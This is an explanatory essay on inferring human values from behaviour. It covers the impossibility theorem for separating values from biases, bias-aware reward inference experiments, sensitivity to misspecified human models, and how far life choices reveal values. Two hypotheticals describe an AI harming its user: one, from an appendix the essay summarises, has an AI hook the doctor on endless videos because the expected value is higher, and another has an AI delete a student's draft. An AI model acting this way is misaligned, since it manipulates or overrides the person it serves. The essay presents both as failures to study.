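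These arguments leave a gap, because the degenerate pairs contain a program for the doctor's policy, and nobody knows what the shortest such program looks like. Her brain presumably contains something like wishes and something like impatience. If the shortest program reproduced her behaviour by representing both, the sensible pair would be about as short as any pair could be, and the degenerate pairs would have to contain that pair. The sensible pair's complexity doesn't rule this out, because her behaviour is complicated too. The long history of failure is also weak evidence, since physicists have not finished their work either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature.

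Gorman and Armstrong restate the result as H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures uncertainty, R is the doctor's values, p is her planner and π is her behaviour. Anyone who knew her values and planner could work out her behaviour, but someone who knew only her behaviour would still be unsure of her values and planner. The inequality is correct, but it still does not show that the simplest pair of values and planner is the wrong one.

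A better reply is that the sensible pair also implies how much the doctor loses in each situation, such as 0.3 from a night of scrolling and nothing from a flat battery. On any of the degenerate accounts, this figure is the same in every situation. A program that yields both her behaviour and this long list of losses must be longer than one that yields her behaviour alone, unless some short calculation leads from the behaviour to the list. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

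In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer focused on this step. The submitted version assumed that the list adds more than a certain number of bits to the policy. The reviewer called this a strong, unjustified assumption and said the threshold seemed contrived to make a proof work. The reviewer also wanted a limit on the "little extra cost", since the number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with it. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the score but still saw little novelty in the regret theorem. Another reviewer objected that the paper contains no data on humans. The theorems do not need such data, but it would strengthen the conjecture about biases.

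If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor might rule out the degenerate explanations, but it would still give no good reason to prefer the explanation that the doctor loves reading to the mirror-image explanation that the doctor hates it.

### Mistakes are partly a matter of judgement

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's problem that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same point about all training on human data. A person who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and further rankings will not show which. *The Specification Trap* also argues that a developer who assumes people have utility functions, and uses the data to fill in the numbers, is already making a normative commitment.

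The comparison with Hume is only partly apt. Whether the doctor feels regret at midnight is a fact about her, and an AI inferring it is looking for a hidden cause, as she is when she infers an illness from symptoms. But people could still disagree about what she values even if they knew all such facts. Suppose the videos soothe her after a long shift, the relief fades within an hour, and most mornings she wishes she had read instead. One friend might count the relief among the things she values, while another might dismiss it as a lapse. More observations of her evenings would not settle their disagreement.

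Looking inside a person's head might provide some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want his money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Someone who could read her thoughts like a computer program would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if we know what the parts of the program refer to, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

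Knowing an agent's complete program can still leave its values unclear. In his essay, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it keeps pressing a different button. We know everything about how the agent works, but not whether the switch overrode what it wants, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys. An app that got the doctor to read every night would raise the same question.

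An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why the uncertainty is dangerous if the AI can influence her. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that the doctor's original wishes are what count, but gives a 5% chance that whatever she ends up wanting counts instead. It can leave her alone, which is worth 5 on either view, or get her hooked on endless videos, which is worth 4.8 by her original wishes and 10 by her new ones. The AI would hook her, because the expected value of doing so is 0.95 × 4.8 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.06, which is more than 5.

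### How people read one another

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. The doctor's sister probably knows whether the doctor would rather be reading. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorems apply to humans too, so the sister must be relying on something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. They call these extra premises normative assumptions, and infer from people's agreement that humans share many of them.

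Gorman and Armstrong give examples of the assumptions we make when we interpret behaviour. We assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that being angry is unpleasant for him. We may also assume that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes, or that she would want to be rid of her unconscious prejudices. Most such assumptions seem too obvious to mention, and they think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. They conclude that an AI cannot learn values from behaviour alone and needs at least some examples that people have interpreted for it.

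A reader of Armstrong's essay thought this exaggerated the difficulty. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, although he could have stabbed himself. He argued that one such observation is enough to reject the reward functions that are zero or reversed, and that a few more obvious constraints would remove most of the other dangerous ones. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to reject, but he expected so many to remain that anyone who excluded them all would have written out the right answer by hand. Neither could show how many constraints are enough. In the doctor's case, the sandwich test rules out the anti-greedy explanation but not the one in which the woman prefers her phone and likes to seem well read.

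Another objection to the poker example is that we could learn what Alice wants by watching her elsewhere, such as how she responds when Bob flirts or what she tells her closest friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that this would work for us, but only because we already interpret flirting and confidences in a particular way. An agent could want Bob yet behave in every situation like someone who wanted money, although it would not seem human to us. He therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". An AI could extract the assumptions it needs from the way people already judge each other, instead of deriving them from first principles.

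A critic in the discussion beneath the essay answered that this only moves the problem, because the methods people use to judge each other are as hard to identify from behaviour as their values are, and the judgements can be wrong. If the doctor's sister thinks the doctor loves reading but would change her mind after a week in the same house, an AI that copied the sister's present opinion would copy her mistake. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, but he did not think either problem was insoluble. He proposed looking in the brain for the situations people imagine and the labels of "better" or "worse" they attach to them. The critic doubted that neuroscience could do this within ten years, and said someone would still have to decide which of the models in a person's head express her own preferences and which represent other people's.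 Even so, the critic called it the most promising approach to learning values.

Researchers who build such systems now often treat the theorem as a constraint on their designs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the reason any method must either assume how people turn goals into behaviour or learn this from cases where the goals are already known. The goal is known when an experimenter sets a robotics task, but for the doctor's evenings, someone would first have to say what she was trying to achieve.

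## Can an AI learn a person's biases together with their values?

An AI cannot infer both a person's values and the way she plans from her behaviour alone, but it might infer both if its developers supply some assumptions about the mistakes people make. Some researchers write a particular bias into the AI's model of a person and estimate its strength from the data. Others have the AI learn how the person plans, usually with some extra information about her goals. The main experiments date from 2015 to 2022, and most use simulated people in small artificial worlds.

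### Writing a bias into the model

Researchers have paid most attention to hyperbolic discounting, in which people mark a reward down steeply for the first short delay and more gently after that. A reward R that arrives after a delay D is worth

V = R / (1 + kD)

to the person now, where k measures her impatience. Suppose k is 1, and a woman on her way to lunch can have a doughnut worth 5 to her in one minute or a salad worth 8 in three minutes. The doughnut scores 5/2 = 2.5 and the salad 8/4 = 2, so she takes the doughnut. Four minutes earlier, the delays were five and seven minutes. The doughnut scored 5/6, or about 0.83, and the salad scored 8/8 = 1. She therefore sets out for the salad and eats the doughnut.

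Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each minute of delay, cannot produce this reversal. The salad always arrives two minutes after the doughnut, so an exponential discounter would prefer the salad whenever 8γ² exceeds 5, however far away both are. An observer who assumed she was rational and reasonably patient would see her eat the doughnut and conclude that she likes it better than the salad.

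Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that can avoid this mistake. Its data are the paths that simulated agents take around a small grid with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. A naive agent expects to stick to its present plan, so it takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The program assigns probabilities to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, random error and type of agent, and updates them by Bayes' rule.

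When the program sees the naive agent's walk, it concludes that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. The lunch example shows how narrow this range can be. If the salad is worth 8, the doughnut must be worth between 4 and 6 when k is 1, and between about 6.8 and 7.1 when k is 0.1. One lapse therefore fits both a very impatient woman who quite likes doughnuts and a slightly impatient one who likes them almost as much as salad. To tell which she is, the program needs to see her choose at other distances.

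In another test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% said she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement, but the human figure has a seven-point margin of error, so it is compatible with an even split. Even clear agreement would show only that the program's assumptions match those of the onlookers, and Evans and colleagues also want a better standard for judging such programs.

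Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled a different departure from rationality, in which people choose among ready-made routines. For example, a person crossing a city may choose between walking and a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, and an AI that overlooked this might conclude that she enjoys taxis. They tested their program on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another that the game has assigned, and it identified the players' targets much more accurately than a standard program did. The drawback is that many sequences of routines could produce the same observed path, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the world.

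### Learning the planner from examples

The AI may also account for the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An AI that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

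Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn the planner from data instead. Because of the impossibility theorem, they still had to make assumptions, one of which was that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life. They also had to rule out that she does the opposite of what she wants. In one version, the AI first watches her do tasks whose rewards it already knows. In the other, it assumes that she is close to optimal.

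The tasks took place on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried positive or negative rewards. There were twelve kinds of simulated walker. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. The other six matched these but also made random errors. A neural network acted as the planner, turning a map and a set of rewards into moves. In the first version, the network learned from 7,000 walks with known rewards, and the program then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce another 1,000 walks. In the second, the network learned to imitate simulated optimal walkers, and the program then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 walks.

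The program scored well if a machine that planned perfectly with the inferred rewards would collect most of the true reward available.

| How the program models the walker | Reward recovered, average over all walkers | Reward recovered, optimal walker | Moves of the optimal walker predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network that assumes noisily rational choice | 80% | 74% | 60% |
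| Network that learns from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 85–86% | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Network that learns planning and rewards together from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choice | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Networks that learned a walker's biases did better than networks that assumed the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues nevertheless thought that a network's approximate planning lost more reward than learning the biases gained, because an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward from the optimal walker. Learning compares better when the results are averaged across walkers. The exact calculation did very well with most of the biased walkers who made no random errors, but recovered only about 9% of the reward from some who did. Systematic biases may have done little harm in these grids because even a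 biased walker usually ends up on the best square, so the program can infer where that square is. The doctor ends most evenings on her phone, so her behaviour would mislead such a program much more.

The network that learned from scratch was the best at predicting the optimal walker's moves but nearly useless for identifying his goals. It recovered 2.6% of the reward from every kind of walker, which suggests that the rewards it inferred depended little on the walker it observed. In effect it had found something like the indifferent planner, which produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward is. The exact calculation predicted the same walker's moves poorly but was excellent at identifying his goals.

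### The easy problem that is still hard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in general terms that good prediction is not enough. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he supposes that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every situation. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. He calls this the easy problem because the AI has all the data it could need, but he argues that nobody knows how to solve it.

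To do more than imitate the doctor, an AI has to count some of her behaviour as mistaken, so the values it infers depend on its model of her mistakes. More data will not correct that model, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann later proved, so on this argument the whole difficulty is modelling mistakes.

One reply is that psychologists can study people's mistakes where the goal is known, such as in games with prizes, and AI developers can apply what they learn elsewhere. Shah and colleagues' first method relies on the same idea. This approach would work for the doctor if she plans her evenings the way she plays games. But while a player who wastes moves is tired or confused, a doctor who seems to waste an evening might instead be recovering from her shift. An AI could not learn to tell these cases apart by studying games. Christiano asks only for a reasonable approximation, though, so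 a rough model of her mistakes might be good enough.

### How accurate must the model be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right. As Skalse and Abate point out, a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Researchers call the mismatch between the AI's model and the person misspecification. If a slightly wrong model led the AI to infer slightly wrong values, developers could expect better results as they improved their models.

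Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin by proving that an AI can badly misjudge a person's values even when its model of how she chooses is only slightly wrong. Suppose the AI has recorded a finite number of choices from a continuous range, such as how hard someone presses a pedal. However small a limit we set on the model's error, there could be a person for whom the error stays within that limit in every situation, but whose values are very far from the ones the AI infers. The proof gives her odd habits at exactly the actions the AI happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely.

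They then assume that people respond smoothly to changes in value. Roughly, if making chocolate more valuable turns someone away from vanilla, making it more valuable still must not turn her back. Under this condition,

average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's real choices diverge from the model's predictions, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee. But the formula limits the squared error, so a model would have to be a hundred times more accurate to make the guaranteed error ten times smaller.

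The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person has two options and rewards of at most 1, and the AI thinks her discount factor is 0.9 when it is really 0.8. Hong and colleagues' formula for this bias gives only an upper limit of 20 on D. That limit rules out almost nothing, because D would be only about 1.6 even if a model predicted a 99-to-1 split for someone who really chose at random.

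Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that modelled them as expert pilots got the pad's location wrong, but its estimate steadily improved as its model came closer to how they played. However, the program had only one number to estimate, and Hong and colleagues improved its model by mixing in the players' recorded behaviour. They could do this because they knew where the pad was, whereas nobody knows the doctor's goals well enough to build such a model of her.

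Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors in values. Suppose the clinic is worth 0.01 to the doctor and the hospital −0.01, and the AI infers the reverse. Each number is wrong by only 0.02, but the AI would choose the wrong job for her. If it instead inferred 10 and −10, the errors would be much larger, but it would choose the right job. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also drop the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best. They conclude from this analysis that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

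Skalse and Abate count a model as safe only if the error stays small for every set of values the person might have. This is a reasonable test for a machine that will optimise someone's life without correction, but it does not measure how often a sensible model of an ordinary person would fail.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) offer some evidence about that from simulations. They simulated eight departures from rationality, including optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. An AI that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could end up with a less accurate estimate of the person's values than it had before observing them. But in many cases an AI that knew the type of bias and misjudged its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm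 than assuming noisy rationality. If real people are similar, knowing that the doctor is impatient at bedtime may matter more than knowing her exact k. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while the doctor may be impatient, overconfident and influenced by habit at once.

### Mistakes that reveal values

Chan and colleagues also found that an AI with the right model can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In one simulation, a driver has to change lanes in traffic. A far-sighted driver slips in between two cars however much she likes speed, so her driving reveals little about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed goes off the road to overtake. The AI began with four possible reward functions. Watching the far-sighted driver left it almost as uncertain as before, while watching the most short-sighted one gave it about as much information as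 ruling out two of the four.

The woman at lunch illustrates why. If the salad is worth 8 and k is 1, her change of mind shows that the doughnut is worth between 4 and 6. A woman who did not discount would eat the salad, which would show only that the doughnut is worth less than 8. The finding is limited, however, because Chan and colleagues compared rational people with people who had each bias at its most informative strength, and they concede that an AI needs a precise model to benefit. A wrong guess about k would shift the doughnut's range without warning.

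Uncertainty about the facts can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and who have to trade one kind of mistake against another. It shows mathematically that their priorities are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if they do not decide optimally. Suppose the doctor is deciding which patients to refer for a cancer scan. If every patient obviously had cancer or obviously did not, an AI could learn nothing about her priorities from her decisions. But if the cases are uncertain and she refers patients as soon as the risk passes 10%, she is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless scan.

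### When knowing the bias is not enough

An AI that knows exactly how a person discounts may still be unable to work out what would be best for her. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (worth −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). She can go home at either stage, which is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she buys the membership. When she reaches the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

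Suppose that another woman gets 1 point from buying the membership, because she likes owning it, but loses 1 by exercising and gets no benefit afterwards. Buying is again worth 1 at the start and exercising is again worth −1 at the gym, so the two women behave identically, even in how often they make random mistakes. But without discounting, the first would gain 13 points by exercising, while the second should keep her membership but not exercise. An assistant trying to correct for both women's impatience could not tell from their behaviour which of them to encourage to exercise.

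Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity of this kind exists for every reward function in nearly every environment that eventually ends. It arises whenever the person weighs the next reward against the present one differently than the AI intends to. They assume the environment stays fixed, so an AI might still learn more by offering the women something new, such as the same benefit without the exercise.

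It is also unclear which plan is best for the first woman. She could stick to her original plan and exercise, or foresee that she will give in and never join. Skalse and Abate observe that when preferences change over time, no policy is unambiguously better than the rest. Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a person's undiscounted rewards as what she really prefers. That is plausible for a salad three minutes away, but it is a normative assumption. Someone else might say that the woman at the gym has found out how much she hates exercise.

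### Words, second thoughts and other people

An assistant could ask the two women why they joined. One might say she wants to be fit, and the other that she likes the idea of being a member. The AI would have to assume that people usually describe their reasons honestly when they have nothing to gain by lying, but this is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of how they plan. Asking fails when people don't know their own reasons, as with the doctor, who believed for years that she had moved to the country because she was tired of the city.

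How people feel afterwards can also help. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets each cigarette. An AI that considered only how often he smokes could predict him very well and still miss what he values. If the woman at the gym wanted to exercise beforehand and is sorry afterwards that she didn't, two of her three judgements agree. But the majority may be wrong, because by the evening she no longer faces the discomfort of exercising and can easily wish she had done it. People also reproach themselves for resting when they badly needed rest.

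Friends and family can supply evidence about a person that she can't supply herself. The doctor's sister may have noticed that the doctor scrolls longest after a patient has died, which suggests that the phone is a comfort as well as a temptation. But other people also have their own standards and interests. A hospital manager might sincerely tell the doctor that she is wasting her talent at the clinic. The doctor's reply would be informative if the AI could tell whether she recognised herself in the remark or was just being polite.

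### Building values out of partial preferences

Armstrong's proposal to look for values in the situations people imagine is the first part of a larger plan, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Someone going to the cinema might imagine going with a friend and prefer that to going alone. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because the imagined scene includes little beyond the film and the friend. He trusts these judgements more than words or actions because a person who knowingly lies still knows what she really thinks.

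If an AI could read such judgements, it could reject the explanation that the doctor hates reading and always does what she hates, because she judges an evening with a novel to be good when she imagines it. It would also find that her judgements contradict each other, since at lunch she imagines the novel and judges it better, but at bedtime she imagines the phone and judges that better.

The second part of the plan is to combine the pieces. By default, Armstrong would add up a person's preferences about the world, since few of them are exact opposites. He thinks preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so he would combine them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Suppose the doctor wants to be both well read and a good sister. One plan for her evenings scores 9 on the first and 0 on the second, and another scores 4 on both. Adding the scores favours the first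 plan, by 9 to 8. Adding their square roots favours the second, by 4 to 3, so this is one way to get the effect he wants.

Her preferences about her own preferences can override these defaults. If she wants her bedtime impulses to count for less, the AI should reduce their weight. It should also correct preferences that rest on false beliefs, but otherwise keep the result close to what she started with. Armstrong wants to write down as many of the choices as he can, so that others can see them, and to make sure the process always produces an answer. He does not claim that any one procedure is right.

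This openness is an advantage over methods whose normative assumptions are hidden in a formula for choice, but someone still has to make those assumptions. Adding up the doctor's preferences requires a common scale. If the AI weighted each judgement by how often she made it, the phone would probably outweigh the novel, because she thinks about the phone forty times a day and the novel once. Weighting them by how strongly she felt might change the answer. As a partial safeguard, Armstrong suggests that small changes to the procedure should never lead to disaster. An assistant could apply this to the doctor by trying several weightings. If all of them kept her sister's messages but gave different results for the novel, it could protect the messages and let her decide about the novel.

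## Do major life choices show what a person values?

Suppose a doctor picks up her phone forty times a day and has moved to a new clinic once. An AI that only counted choices would give far more weight to the phone when inferring her values, but most people would give more weight to the move. To find out what someone cares about, they would ask about work, marriage, children or faith before asking how that person spends the evenings.

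### Why a career might reveal more than a click

Life choices have high stakes. If the doctor is noisily rational, she might waste an hour every night, but she would seldom choose a whole career against her own preferences. Hyperbolic discounting is also less likely to have misled her, because she applied months before she started work, when neither job offered an immediate reward.

Her sacrifice also helps to measure how strongly she preferred the clinic. Suppose she had both offers and the hospital paid $60,000 a year more. If she understood what she was choosing, everything else about the clinic was worth at least $60,000 a year more to her than everything else about the hospital. Her scrolling provides no such figure, since she gives up only an hour for it.

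Long deliberation is less convincing evidence of what a person values. People often think longest about options that seem about equally good, and a noisily rational person chooses between such options almost at random. A doctor who chose the clinic within an hour may have revealed a stronger preference than one who agonised for a year.

People don't always want to decide by deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an experiment in which Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to choose between two possible partners. One was a better match according to a method that participants could assume was accurate, and the other simply felt right. Participants strongly favoured the partner who felt right, and they saw the choice as a matter of being authentic. Their feelings might have reflected something they valued that the method left out, or just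 a passing attraction, and an observer who saw only the choice could not tell which.

### One choice with many possible causes

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the doctor ranks purpose above comfort. It estimates that she would move to the clinic with probability 0.6 if she does and 0.3 if she doesn't. After she moves, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

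The doctor's move to a village, the most important decision of her career, raises the estimate only from 50% to 67%. The calculation depends on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.3, and high stakes help only if they change that ratio. A doctor who puts comfort first could also move to a village for many reasons, such as a cheaper house, a partner's job or a wish to escape a bullying head of department.

A second independent move with the same probabilities would raise the estimate to 80%, and a third to 89%. But few people make three such moves, and the moves are rarely independent. After five years in the village, the doctor has a house there and knows her neighbours, so her decision to stay is partly a result of her earlier decision to move.

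Her choice also shows only how she ranked the options she had. If no hospital in the city would let her follow the same patients for years, she may have accepted village life so that she could. An AI that doesn't know which jobs were open to her could conclude that she loves the countryside.

People's wants can also adapt to their limits. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive if it changes this way without the person intending it, unlike when people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Suppose the doctor once failed to get a research post and within a year sincerely found research dull. Both her words and her behaviour would now show indifference to research. An assistant could test this by telling her about a new research post.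 If her interest returned, the assistant would still have to decide whether it had uncovered something she valued or revived a disappointment she was glad to have left behind.

### Letting a coin decide

The case for trusting life choices assumes that people judge them well. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) tested this with people who could not make up their minds. They tossed a virtual coin on Levitt's website, and he asked them to act on the result for the next two months. Of 22,511 usable tosses, about 8,000 concerned choices that other people had rated as important, such as whether to quit a job, leave a partner or have a child. Two and six months later, Levitt asked participants what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

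On the important questions, people whose coin toss favoured change were 11 percentage points more likely to report a change than people whose toss went against it. So 11 in 100 people would have done the opposite if their coin had landed the other way. An observer who inferred these people's values from what they did would have mistaken the coin's effect for evidence of their values.

Levitt also wanted to know whether the changes made people happier. Six months on, people who had made an important change were about 1 point happier than those who had not, but they may have differed in other ways from the start. He therefore compared everyone whom the coin told to change with everyone whom it told to stay, since only luck separated the two groups. The first group was about 0.24 points happier. If the coin affected happiness only by causing some people to change, the whole difference came from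 the 11 in 100 who did so, and they gained an average of

0.24 / 0.11 ≈ 2.15 points

when Levitt's unrounded figures are used. The standard error is 0.65, so the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4.

If people weigh their options correctly, those who are torn between two options should on average do equally well with either. Levitt's participants did better when they made a change, so he suggests people may be too cautious about important changes. If he is right, an observer should infer less about a person's values from a decision to stay in a job than from a decision to leave it.

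The experiment has several limits. The participants tended to be young, educated and male, most had heard of it through Levitt's popular work, and they were willing to let a coin influence their lives. Those who followed the coin were more likely to answer the survey, which may explain about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. The estimates for individual choices are very rough. Quitting a job seems to add 5.2 points to a person's happiness, with a standard error of 2.3, on a scale only nine points long. Levitt found no clear effect of deciding to have a child, but few participants could have had a baby within six months of the toss. The coin had no detectable effect on whether people moved house in the first two months, so the experiment provides little evidence about choices like the doctor's.

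Participants' predictions of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Of those who had said they were certain to make a change, only about 80% had made it two months later if the coin came up for change, and fewer than half had if it came up against. An AI that relied on people's stated plans would often have been wrong.

### Choosing something other than happiness

Levitt's result would show that people chose badly only if they wanted happiness. Someone might stay in a dull job for her children's sake, knowing that she would be happier if she left. The journal version, Levitt (2021), partly addresses this by reporting that people whose coin toss came up in favour of change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

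In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied how often people choose an option they think will make them less happy. They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, respondents could take a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. The researchers asked which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

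The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. Predicted happiness was the best single guide to respondents' choices, but they were more likely to choose the option with more money than to predict that it would make them happier. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness also helped to explain their choices. The two answers agreed least often in scenarios designed to resemble decisions that students considered important in their own lives.

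This is some evidence that major choices reveal more than minor ones. If people depart from their own happiness most often in important decisions, an observer may be able to learn from those decisions what else they care about. But social status is one of those other things, and few people would list it among their considered values. The doctor's move might reflect a sense of purpose, or a wish for people to see her as a doctor who gave up money for a village.

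All these choices were hypothetical. A later study, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. These rankings had real consequences, because a national scheme uses them to assign students to hospitals. The survey asked students how happy they expected to be at each hospital and what they expected of its other features, such as prestige. The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between these features than their expected happiness did. This difference does not show that the students were mistaken. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists have misunderstood what people want, and that choices like these are not errors.

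### When the choice changes the chooser

So far the doctor's values have stayed the same while an observer tries to infer them, but some choices change the values of the person who makes them. In her 2006 essay *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. According to decision theory, people should choose what best satisfies their preferences, and she thinks this works only for medium-sized decisions. A big decision can change a person's core beliefs and desires, and it cannot be undone. If the doctor's preferences before the move favour one life and her preferences afterwards favour the other, decision theory has no rule for which set the doctor should use.

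Ullmann-Margalit calls such choices opting, and her earlier abstract *Opting* contrasts them with converting and drifting. Drifting is a particular problem for an observer, because a person can end up with a new life without choosing it. The doctor might have covered for a colleague at the clinic one weekend, then agreed to a month, then rented a room. Each step would have been too small to reveal much, and an AI looking for the moment when she chose purpose over comfort would not find one.

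The philosopher L. A. Paul develops a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she fundamentally cares about. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it recommend it warmly, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and the bite itself may have caused their enthusiasm.

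Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Many people decide by comparing what their life would be like with and without a child. Paul argues that they can't make this comparison because they don't know what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't say how much they would value it. Parenthood may also change their preferences, so even an accurate forecast of the experience would not tell them how they will feel about it. Some parents get roughly what they expected, some regret having a child, and some find that parenthood changes them into people who are glad they had one.

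If Paul is right, deciding to have a child does not show that a person values being a parent, because she does not yet know what that is like. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally if she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. If a couple had a baby for this reason, their choice would show curiosity, but almost any observer would conclude that they valued family life.

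The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replies that people often know a good deal beforehand. Someone who brought up a much younger brother, or saw a close friend become a parent, has evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul answers that for such a person parenthood may not be transformative, because the crucial experience came earlier. This preserves her definition but means her conclusion applies to fewer people. If the doctor spent three months in a village practice as a student, her later move is some evidence of how she values that kind of work, and an observer would learn more from knowing about the placement than from knowing the size of the pay cut.

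Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue instead that a prospective parent can rely on how other parents feel. If everyone who looks into a certain box enjoys it, but nobody can describe what they saw, looking is a reasonable choice even though you can't know what it will be like. Paul objects that a person who decides like this is borrowing other people's values when she should be deciding for herself. This is a reasonable worry for someone who wants to choose authentically, but it does not show that other parents' testimony is useless as evidence.

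Sarah Moss points out that a statistic about a group may not apply to a particular member. Suppose half of all women find childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one cannot assume that her chance is a half. An AI with records of thousands of rural doctors would face the same problem, because it would have to know which of them resembled this doctor in relevant ways.

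### Values that a person is still learning

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard doubts that big choices are such leaps. She objects that a wish for discovery cannot explain why someone would choose one unknown life over another. On her account, people often act for the sake of values they have only begun to grasp. For example, a beginner at wine tasting can't yet appreciate what experts taste, but she has some idea that it is worth appreciating and is trying to become someone who can. Callard calls reasons of this kind proleptic. She also argues that the decision to have a child is usually one moment in a much longer process, since many people spend years thinking and learning about parenthood first.

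The doctor may have moved to the village because she admired an older colleague who had known some families for three generations, and hoped to come to care about patients in the same way. Her choice would then reveal a value that she did not yet fully hold. An AI that measured her values by what she enjoyed could have missed this, because she may have found the village boring for the first two years. Her efforts over time, such as the books she read and the extra visits she made, would have been better evidence. They still wouldn't be conclusive, since someone who only wanted to look dedicated might do the same things while people were watching.

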